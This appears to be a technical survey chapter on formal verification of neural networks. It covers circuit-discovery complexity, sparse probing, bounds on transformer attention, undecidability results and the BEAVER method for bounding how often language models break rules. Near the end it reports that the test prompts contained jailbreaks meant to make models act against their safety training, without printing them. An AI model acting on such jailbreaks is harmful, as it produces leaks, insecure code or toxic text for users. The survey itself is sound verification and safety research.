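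Finding the blocking sets takes the most computation. The algorithm tests components one at a time, then in pairs, then in triples, skipping any group that contains a known blocking set. After each round, it computes a minimum hitting set and uses the verifier to check whether that set is a matching circuit. If it is, no smaller circuit exists. Otherwise, some blocking sets are still missing from the list, but the size of the hitting set is already a lower bound on the size of any matching circuit, because adding sets to the list can't make the minimum smaller.

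At worst, a timeout in a greedy pass leaves an unnecessary component in the circuit. But if the hitting-set algorithm counted a group whose check timed out as a blocking set, its lower bound could be too high, because only a counterexample proves that a group is blocking.

Hadad and colleagues ran this method on the MNIST network for 50 images, with groups of up to three neurons. There are 6,579 such groups among 34 neurons, so they spread the queries over 14 parallel workers and limited each query to 30 seconds. In some runs the hitting set was itself a matching circuit, and in some the greedy circuit was as small as the bound. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, as we would expect if the criterion is monotonic in practice.

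### How hard the problem is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many of these searches are intractable in the worst case. They studied fully connected networks, which also make up a large part of every transformer. Deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons reproduces the network's output on a single input is NP-complete, so researchers could translate the problem into a SAT formula and use existing solvers.

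Deciding whether some circuit matches on every input belongs to a harder class, Σ₂ᵖ. One SAT problem covers only the search for a candidate circuit, and each candidate must then be checked in a separate problem. The hitting-set algorithm does this by using one solver to propose circuits and another to check them.

Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network has few layers. Approximation doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms.

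For a single input, however, a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. One popular automated method removes components one at a time if the effect on behavior is small, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding such circuits. This would explain why its results often look convincing on the test data but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs. Trained networks could still have structure that makes the search easier than the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

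### Finding neurons in a language model

The circuit experiments involved at most 72 components. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used exact optimization on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but for a different question. It looked for neurons that indicate whether a text has some feature, such as being Python code or containing the phrase "social security".

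They ran the models on labeled text and recorded the activations of the neurons in each layer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. An ordinary probe uses every neuron in the layer. A sparse probe may use only k of them:

minimize Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖² subject to at most k nonzero weights in w

Here xᵢ is the list of activations for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is not. The first term penalizes wrong or uncertain predictions, and the second keeps the weights small.

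Finding the best weights is easy once the neurons are chosen, but choosing the neurons is hard. A layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which gives about 10²⁹ possible sets of eight. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) presents an exact method for such problems that uses cutting planes. Each time the method trains a probe on one set of neurons, it also derives a linear inequality that puts an upper bound on how well every other set could do.

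Suppose we want the best single neuron out of three. A probe on neuron 1 has a loss of 10, and the calculation also yields

loss ≥ 13 − 3z₁ − 6z₂ − 2z₃

For neuron 2 alone, the right side is 7, so neuron 2 might beat the loss of 10 we already have. For neuron 3 alone, it is 11, so neuron 3 cannot beat that loss. We train a probe on neuron 2 and get a loss of 8, so neuron 2 is the best choice, and we never had to train a probe on neuron 3. On larger problems, a mixed-integer solver uses all the inequalities collected so far to propose the next set, and stops when the lowest loss those inequalities allow equals the best loss found.

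Gurnee and colleagues call their version optimal sparse probing. They compared it with faster heuristics for k from 1 to 8. The scores below are F1 scores on new text. F1 combines the fraction of the probe's detections that are correct with the fraction of true cases it detects, and its maximum is 1.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
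| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in an ordinary probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

The exact method was slightly ahead for k from 2 to 5 and slightly behind for larger k. It can fall behind because minimizing the loss on the training text doesn't always maximize the F1 score on new text. Gurnee and colleagues also limited it to 60 seconds. It often reached that limit, especially for larger k, so many of its results had no proof of optimality.

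To save time, they also gave the exact method only the 50 neurons with the largest differences in average activation, while the heuristics could choose from 1,024. Such a filter can discard useful neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is the feature plus some noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The second neuron has the same average whether or not the feature is present, so the filter drops it, but subtracting it from the first would leave exactly the feature. A proof that a set is the best choice from those 50 neurons does not cover sets that include a discarded neuron.

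Gurnee and colleagues conclude that fast heuristics should first find the promising neurons and layers, and exact methods should then improve and verify the result.

### Why the size of the model hardly mattered

The solver receives a table with one row for each example and one column for each neuron, not the language model itself. Filling in the table requires running the model, but no search or proof. The largest model has about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times as many neurons per layer, and filtering reduces both tables to 50 columns.

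The proof therefore shows only that the probe is the best one for the recorded examples in the table. A verified circuit, by contrast, matches its network on every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. An optimal probe's meaning also depends on how the researchers chose the examples. If all the examples are names of people, some labeled as politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron.

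The proof also doesn't show whether the chosen neurons affect the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their gender or occupation. Switching off individual neurons of this kind hardly changed the models' answers about those facts. The models may have worked out the facts in earlier layers, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

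Gurnee and colleagues report a negative result that matters for detecting dishonest output. They looked for neurons that respond to false statements, but sparse probes performed poorly. Accuracy kept improving as probes used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Even then, they suspect the probe was detecting a reaction to unexpected text rather than falsehood itself.

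The filter to 50 neurons may no longer be necessary. Bertsimas and colleagues already reported optimal solutions within minutes for problems with tens of thousands of examples and features. Prastakos, Behdin and Mazumder (2025) write in *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming* that current methods can handle millions of variables in minutes for the related problem of best-subset selection, which predicts a number from at most k variables. They tested their own method, which also protects the privacy of the people in the data, on up to 10,000 variables. A whole layer of a language model is within this range, but its activations may be harder to work with than the data in those tests because many neurons carry overlapping information.

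More data can matter more than a faster solver. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the exact method on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. With enough examples, it found all of them and no false ones. With fewer examples, it was slow and chose the wrong features. In a small sample, the wrong set of features can have the lowest loss by chance, so proving that a set is optimal doesn't show that it is the true one.

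### The best description of a neuron

One approach to describing what a neuron in an image network responds to combines labeled concepts into a logical formula, such as "(table or sink) and white". The formula's score is the number of pixels that both fit the formula and lie where the neuron is active, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so earlier methods used beam search, which extends only the few best partial formulas at each step.

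La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, showed how to compute the best formula. Their search doesn't use a mixed-integer solver, but like one, it discards groups of candidates by bounding their scores. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels and "sky" covers 20 of them. A formula that only narrows "sky", such as "sky and blue", can cover at most those 20 active pixels, so its score is at most 0.2. If another formula already scores 0.25, the search can skip every formula that only narrows "sky". In the hardest setting, the search computed the exact score of only 47 formulas per neuron on average.

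It took 5,768 seconds per neuron, about the same as the original beam search (5,929 seconds), but newer beam searches need only about two minutes. Comparing the results showed how often beam search had missed the best formula:

| Network | Formulas that were not optimal | Average score, beam search | Average score, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
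| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages cover only the neurons for which the two methods disagreed. For one neuron, beam search returned the formula above about tables and sinks, which scored 0.036. The best formula was "(white and table) or sink", which scored 0.040. The improvements in score are small, but they can change the description, since the second formula also includes sinks that aren't white.

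All the scores are also very low. The exact result shows that no formula of up to three of these concepts would score much better, which beam search alone could not establish. A better description would need different concepts or a longer formula.

### Choosing which data to label

In the third kind of problem, the items are data points. A developer may have a large collection of unlabeled images and enough money to label b of them. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives an upper bound on the loss that results from training on only the chosen points. Minimizing this bound leads to the k-center problem:

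choose b points so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point is as small as possible

This largest distance is called the radius. The greedy method repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. For example, with b = 2 and six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, a greedy method that starts at 0 adds 12, which gives a radius of 2. The best choice is 1 and 11, which gives a radius of 1.

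The greedy radius is at most twice the best possible radius. If the greedy method ends with a radius of r, its b chosen points and the point farthest from them are all at least r apart. For any choice of b centers, two of these b + 1 points must share a nearest center, and that center is at least r/2 from one of them, so no choice has a radius below r/2. In the example, the greedy radius is 2, so no choice has a radius below 1, and the points 1 and 11 are optimal because they achieve a radius of 1.

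On most data, the greedy result only places the smallest achievable radius somewhere between r/2 and r. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* narrows this range by using a mixed-integer program to check whether b points can achieve a given radius δ, then lowering δ if they can and raising it if they can't. Binary variables record which points are centers and which center covers each point. Because every pair of points needs a variable, 10,000 images produce 100 million variables. The difficulty grows with the amount of data, not the size of the model.

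The program can also leave a limited number of outliers uncovered. Without this option, one corrupted image far from everything else would use up a label. The option is risky for safety data, because a rare but dangerous request may also be far from everything else, and the solver could leave it uncovered.

A greedy selection with an approximation ratio of 2 has a radius at most twice the best possible, but it may share no points with the best selection. The ratio also applies only to the distance the developer has defined. If that distance places a harmful prompt close to a harmless one, nothing in the objective favors including both, whether the selection is greedy or exact.

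The greedy method also has a guaranteed ratio for the prompt problem at the start of this section. It always exposes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many faults as the best selection of k prompts. It may therefore expose over a third fewer faults than the best selection, and the ratio doesn't show which faults it misses. A tester who needs to expose a particular fault can add that as a constraint to the integer program, and the solver will then find the best selection that exposes it or prove that no selection of k prompts can.

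## What can be proved about transformers

Today's large language models are transformers, which combine ordinary layers with attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw information from the other parts. Attention cannot be split into a finite list of linear cases, so the encodings used for ReLU networks don't work for it. Researchers can compute exact answers for single pieces of a transformer and for small, modified transformers. For larger models they have only bounds, which quickly become loose.

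### Why attention breaks the ReLU encodings

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head computes three further lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the n tokens it can read, then takes a weighted average of their values:

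scoreⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

weightⱼ = e^scoreⱼ / (e^score₁ + … + e^scoreₙ)

output = weight₁v₁ + … + weightₙvₙ

Here d is the length of the query, and the formula for the weights is the softmax function. If a head reads two tokens with scores 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the tokens' values are 1 and −1, the head outputs 0.76.

Each attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. A ReLU network becomes linear once a solver has chosen which ReLUs are active, but no such choice makes the product of two variables linear. Softmax has no linear pieces either, and the last step multiplies the attention weights by the values.

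Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so the divisor changes with the input. Batch normalization, common in image classifiers, divides by constants once training is over, so a solver can encode it exactly.

One way to keep verification exact is to change the model. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. With two tokens, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (1 + score₁ − score₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. This function has three linear pieces, so binary variables can represent it. Attention still multiplies variables together, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) notes that this approach allows exact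 reasoning but scales less well than bounding.

### Enclosing a product between planes

If a verifier knows a range for x and a range for y, it can enclose the product xy between planes. Suppose x lies between 0 and 2 and y between 1 and 3. Neither x nor 3 − y can be negative, so x(3 − y) ≥ 0, which gives xy ≤ 3x. The other three pairs of limits work the same way:

- xy ≤ 3x
- xy ≤ x + 2y − 2
- xy ≥ x
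- xy ≥ 3x + 2y − 6

Which upper plane is better depends on the point:

| x | y | xy | 3x | x + 2y − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The standard earlier method always used the plane 3x. Liu and colleagues' tool, BuFFeT, uses a mixture of the two:

xy ≤ (1 − α)·3x + α·(x + 2y − 2)

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. One version of BuFFeT sets α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, and the other tunes it by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of its linear bounds on ReLUs.

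No choice of α helps at the center of the box, where both planes give 3 and the product is 2. The error there is a quarter of the product of the widths of x and y. A head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, adds 64 such products to get one score and divides the sum by 8. If every number in the query and key has a range of width w, the bound on the score is too high by 2w² at the center. This error is 0.5 for w = 0.5 and 8 for w = 2, which multiplies the bound on e^score by 1.65 and almost 3,000 respectively.

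The next layer starts from the widened ranges. As a rough illustration, suppose each layer widens ranges of width w to w + 2w².

| Width at the start | After 2 layers | After 6 layers | After 8 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 8.9 | 55,000 |

Real layers don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows why a verifier can do well on a small change to the input and fail completely on one twice as large.

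### Where a head looks and what it reads

Even with perfect bounds on the scores, a verifier's bound on the output can be far from the true maximum, because each token's score and value depend on the same input. Suppose a head reads two tokens. One has score 0 and value 0. The other has score t and value −t, where t is between −1 and 1. The output is highest at t = −1, where the second token has value 1 but a weight of only 0.27, so the true maximum is 0.27. A verifier that bounds weights and values separately combines the highest value, 1, with the highest weight, 0.73, and gets an upper bound of 0.73.

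*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound that a verifier can get from the ranges of the scores alone. The paper proves that the worst case puts each score at one end of its range and that, after sorting the tokens by value, the verifier has to try only about as many combinations as there are tokens. The bound improved verification of attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. In the example above, the bound would still be 0.73, because the ranges don't capture how the score and the value move together.

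*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) keeps this connection by adding variables for the products of attention weights and token changes. Halving the allowed change to the tokens reduces the bound's error to about a quarter. The method's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

Each of these bounds applies to a single attention head and a change made to its input after layer normalization. The bounds do not cover the layers before or after that head.

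For one important case, Ataei gives an exact method. Suppose the token doing the reading is fixed, so its query is too, and an attacker can replace each of the other words with a listed synonym. To find out whether the output can exceed 2, the verifier computes e^score × (value − 2) for every option:

| Word | e^score | Value | e^score × (value − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | 1 | 0 | −2 |
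| Second word, option 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second word, option 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Third word, option 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Third word, option 2 | 2 | −1 | −6 |

The output exceeds 2 only if the last column adds up to more than 0. The best options add up to −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, so the output can't exceed 2. Repeating the calculation with other thresholds gives the exact maximum, 5/3.

The verifier considers each option separately, so ten words with five options each require only 50 numbers per threshold, even though they make almost ten million sentences. The method also works for words that vary over a continuous region, and on GPT-2 it took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

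The problem becomes much harder if the reading token also varies over a continuous region. Ataei proved that it is NP-hard for a single head with only two tokens, one of them the reading token, when both vary in boxes. The proof reduces max-cut, the problem of splitting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them, to maximizing a score.

Unless P = NP, no fast method can bound the output of every such head even to within 1/200 of its range when the score between the two tokens can change by between 1.12 and 2.

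### Questions that no algorithm can always settle

Some verification questions about whole transformers are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. The usual test question is whether a transformer accepts any text at all. A verifier that can't decide this also can't prove that a bad output never occurs.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is undecidable whether a softmax transformer with only two attention layers accepts at least one text. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, no information about word order, and inputs of any length. Such a transformer can count how often each token occurs and check whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For instance, it could accept a text only if the square of the number of "a" tokens is one more than twice the square of the number of "b" tokens. The transformer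 accepts some text exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Transformer | Input length | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, two attention layers, exact arithmetic | Any | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
| Hard attention, expressive position information | Any | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |
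| Hard attention, expressive position information | At most n | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits per number | Any | Does it accept any text? | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Two attention layers with one head each, finite arithmetic | Limited | Does it never give a certain output? | co-NP-complete |
| Each head reads exactly one token | Any | Do two transformers accept the same texts? | EXPSPACE-complete |

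The three middle results on acceptance come from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024). A hard-attention head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring tokens and gives the rest none. The position information must include each token's position i and the sum of the numbers up to i. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

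With a length limit n, the problem is NP-complete if its size is measured by n itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if its size is measured by the number of digits needed to write n. The time needed to solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem can grow exponentially with its size, even for a solver that always guesses correctly.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves the result on avoiding an output, which holds even without feed-forward or normalization layers. This means anyone can quickly check a prompt that triggers the bad output, but proving that no such prompt exists is hard in the worst case. The last row of the table comes from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025). EXPSPACE-complete problems can require an exponential amount of memory.

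Even for inputs of fixed size, it is unknown whether exact verification is always possible for networks that use the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that combine ReLU with sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm can verify all such networks if and only if an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed the latter problem in the 1950s, and it is still open. *Verisig* (2018) notes that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

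Half of the equivalence proof also applies to attention, though the full equivalence does not cover it. A solver can rewrite the sigmoid y = e^x/(e^x + 1) as y(e^x + 1) = e^x, and softmax in the same way. So an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify softmax attention over inputs of fixed length. If users accept a small error in the output, verifying sigmoid networks becomes NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

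Deployed language models have limited context and finite precision, so the undecidability results do not apply to them directly. A verifier could in principle try every input, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs alone.

### The transformers verified so far

The verification competition includes two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. They have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, two or three layers, and batch normalization instead of layer normalization. Some tools cannot handle even these small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers, while nnenum is a verifier for ReLU networks.

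BuFFeT was tested on larger models, ten transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. There were five for each of two datasets: four standard models with one to six layers, and a version of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The tests consisted of 140 verification tasks per model, or 1,400 in total. In each task, the verifier looked for the largest distance the embedding of a single word could move without changing the classification.

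The tuned version of BuFFeT did better than the earlier method on most tasks and worse on only one, and its advantage grew with depth. The two performed about equally with one layer, but with six layers BuFFeT's distance was up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large.

The price was time. These are the averages for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews:

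| Model | Earlier method | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Across all ten models, tuning took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long as the earlier method. The rule-based version added little time but improved the distance by at most a factor of 1.8, and on some tasks it did worse than the earlier method.

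The standard models are also easier to verify than ordinary transformers because their normalization doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Both methods only compute bounds, so nobody knows how much further the word could move.

Verifiers can handle larger networks if those networks have no attention. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) checked a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. Allowing each input to change by up to 0.05, they proved robustness for four of ten planning problems and found counterexamples for the other six. The checks took 2.6 seconds on average. The network is a multilayer perceptron, built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Because it has none of the products or softmax used in attention, its size is weak evidence of how large a transformer verifiers could handle.

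### Verifying a small classifier on top of embeddings

Another approach verifies only a small ReLU network that classifies the transformer's output. The transformer turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which developers shorten to 30 before the small network classifies it. The competition's safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the 1,080 text-classifier queries mentioned earlier, contains networks of this kind with about 4,000 parameters. One of them recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that the system can answer truthfully.

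To specify the property, developers take a question such as "Are you a robot?", generate variations of it, and draw a box around the embeddings of these variations. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This is an ordinary query about a small ReLU network, and the leading tools solve it.

However, the proof covers a box of vectors, and nobody has proved which sentences fall inside it, so a new rephrasing may fall outside. If the box's range in each of the 30 dimensions included 95% of all rephrasings, and the dimensions were independent, only about 21% (0.95³⁰) would fall inside the whole box. Developers can make the box larger, but then it may also include sentences with a different meaning, for which the guaranteed answer would be wrong.

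The same gap affects BuFFeT's results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's embedding may contain few real words. If it contains no other words, the proof applies only to the original sentence. Ataei's exact method avoids this problem by using listed synonyms, which are all real words, but it covers only one head.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

General-purpose verifiers do not use knowledge of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers who understand a model's mechanism can write a shorter proof about it. They trained small transformers to return the largest number in a list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

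Suppose the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists, and the simplest proof is to run the model on every one. But if researchers discover that the model works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it, they can check fewer cases. The last number in the list supplies the query, so for each possible last number and each possible largest number, they can calculate how much attention each smaller number would take away. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these combinations.

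The proof then assumes that the other positions contain whichever smaller numbers push the model most strongly toward a wrong answer. If the model still returns the largest number, it does so for every list of that kind. With 20 numbers per list, there would be about 10³⁶ lists, but the number of combinations would stay the same.

Such a proof can fail for lists that the model handles correctly, because the worst attention and the worst effect on the output may never occur together. Its accuracy bound is then lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

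The main obstacle reported in these experiments is "structureless errors", the small irregular numbers that remain after researchers subtract the pattern they understand from a table of weights. If a calculation adds 64 of these leftovers, each of size 0.1 with a random sign, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.8. A short proof can't check the signs, so it has to allow for the worst case of 6.4. These allowances multiply as the calculation passes through several tables of weights, and a large model has many more of these tables than the single-layer transformers in the experiments.

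A readable program would avoid the leftovers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program that checks for balanced brackets, for example, counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It rejects the text if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones or if the totals differ at the end.

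Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems whose checkers use SMT solvers. These checkers can prove, for example, that two programs accept the same texts of every length. Learning and verifying a program together took at most 300 seconds on each of their benchmarks. The general problem is undecidable, so a checker may never finish.

The proof applies to the program, not to a transformer. Jiang and colleagues learn the program from examples using a separate search, so a transformer trained on the same examples could behave differently on other texts.

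### The distance to frontier models

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters in 61 layers and accepts up to 128,000 tokens, according to its model card. It is about 100,000 times as large and ten times as deep as BuFFeT's largest model, which has six layers and, by a rough count, nine million weights excluding its word embeddings. BuFFeT's tasks also involved changing only one word of a short review.

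Some of this gap is computational. Ataei's method took a median of 22 seconds for a head with five input tokens and 382 seconds for one with 13. At GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens, the method's main table would have about 39 billion entries for a single head, unless researchers find a way to split it. Better algorithms and more hardware could help, as dividing the work among graphics processors does for CROWN.

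Even a verifier that finishes quickly can prove nothing if its bounds are too loose. In the ten-layer illustration, calculating the final width of 55,000 takes no longer than calculating a width of 0.31. Splitting the input region to tighten the bounds is practical only when few inputs vary, as with ACAS Xu. Ataei's approximation result also rules out a fast method that is always accurate, even for one attention head.

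A fast and perfectly tight verifier would still need a specification. Local robustness is a suitable specification for images because a tiny change to every pixel leaves the content the same. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it, so no measure of distance between sentences separates harmless changes from important ones.

Developers can state some rules about text exactly. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a model that should accept a text only if every key from one list is immediately followed by a value from another. A short program can check whether a given text obeys this rule, even when no verifier can prove that a large model always follows it.

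## Bounding how often a large language model breaks a rule

A program that checks whether a text breaks a rule can also help prove a bound on how often a language model breaks it. The verifier runs the model to find its possible responses to a prompt and their probabilities, and the program checks each response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a branch-and-bound search, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each branch is the beginning of a response, whereas earlier verifiers branched on inputs or on the states of ReLUs.

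Wadhwa and colleagues call the checking program an oracle. It can be a search for forbidden words, a code scanner or a trained classifier, as long as it reads only the response and always returns the same result for the same text.

### The tree of possible responses

A language model writes one token at a time. Each run takes the prompt and the response so far and returns a probability for every possible next token, including a special token that ends the response. Multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens gives the probability of a whole response. BEAVER puts bounds on

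P = total probability of all complete responses that the oracle accepts

This is the chance that the model obeys the rule when it answers one fixed prompt.

Suppose a user asks for a command that lists files, such as "ls", and the rule forbids commands that delete them, such as "rm". At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable open branch. If the branch is a complete response, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to see how the branch continues.

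| Step | Result | Good | Bad | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | "ls" 0.75, "rm" 0.22, anything else 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on "ls" | Ends there 0.70, continues 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Check the response "ls" | Accepted | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Run it on "rm" | Ends there 0.20, continues 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Check the response "rm" | Rejected | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

P is at least 0.7, because 0.7 of the probability is confirmed good, and at most 0.8, because 0.2 is confirmed bad. The width of the interval, 0.1, is the probability not yet confirmed as either.

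For some rules, nothing the model writes later can undo a violation, so the oracle can reject a partial response as soon as it breaks the rule. Here it could reject everything that starts with "rm", which saves one run of the model and narrows the interval to 0.7–0.78.

### Why the bounds hold

Every possible response is either one that the oracle has judged or a continuation of exactly one open branch. The probabilities of a branch's continuations add up to the branch's probability, so an open branch can add anything from zero to its full probability to P. The lower bound assumes that every open branch adds zero, and the upper bound assumes that each adds its full probability. Running the model divides a branch into smaller ones without changing the interval, while each verdict narrows it. A user can therefore stop the search at any time and still have a valid interval.

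This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. BEAVER runs the model, so it needs no relaxation of attention, the operation that makes transformer weights so hard to verify. A larger model takes more compute per run but doesn't loosen the bounds.

The user sets a tolerance ε, and the search ends when no open branch has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier can reach this point with fewer runs of the model than their selection rule needs. Any verifier must run the model on every partial response more probable than ε. Because a continuation is never more probable than its beginning, BEAVER runs the model on all of these partial responses before any others, and then stops.

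Expanding the most probable branch first does not guarantee that the interval shrinks as fast as possible. Suppose one open branch has a probability of 0.3 and splits into thousands of continuations, while another has a probability of 0.2 and ends with the next token. BEAVER starts with the first branch, although the second would narrow the interval by 0.2 almost immediately.

The stopping rule can also make BEAVER miss easy improvements to its bounds. In the paper's worked example, BEAVER stops with an interval of 0.58 to 0.91, which is too wide to decide whether P reaches 0.9. But four of the open branches are complete responses, which the oracle could check without running the model again. Checking them would narrow the interval to 0.66 to 0.88 and show that P is below 0.9.

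### Five models and three rules

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five people with their email addresses and then names a sixth person. The response breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program just before a line known to be insecure. The oracle is a scanner that looks for insecure patterns.
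- **Toxicity.** The model continues the beginning of a sentence. The oracle is a classifier called Detoxify, and a response breaks the rule if any beginning of it scores 0.5 or more for toxicity.

Each of the 300 prompts per task also contained a jailbreak, a text meant to make the model act against its safety training. Responses could have at most 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if the upper bound on P was below 0.9, and as safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9. It left the remaining prompts undecided.

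| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |
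| All five | 768 / 641 / 91 | 592 / 214 / 694 | 969 / 218 / 313 |

BEAVER left 6% of cases undecided on privacy, 21% on toxicity and 46% on code. The privacy intervals were narrow, with an average width of at most 0.043 for any model. Average widths ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 for toxicity, and the average for Qwen3-4B on code was about 0.25. The largest model had the narrowest toxicity intervals, so model size does not explain the wide ones. A prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks.

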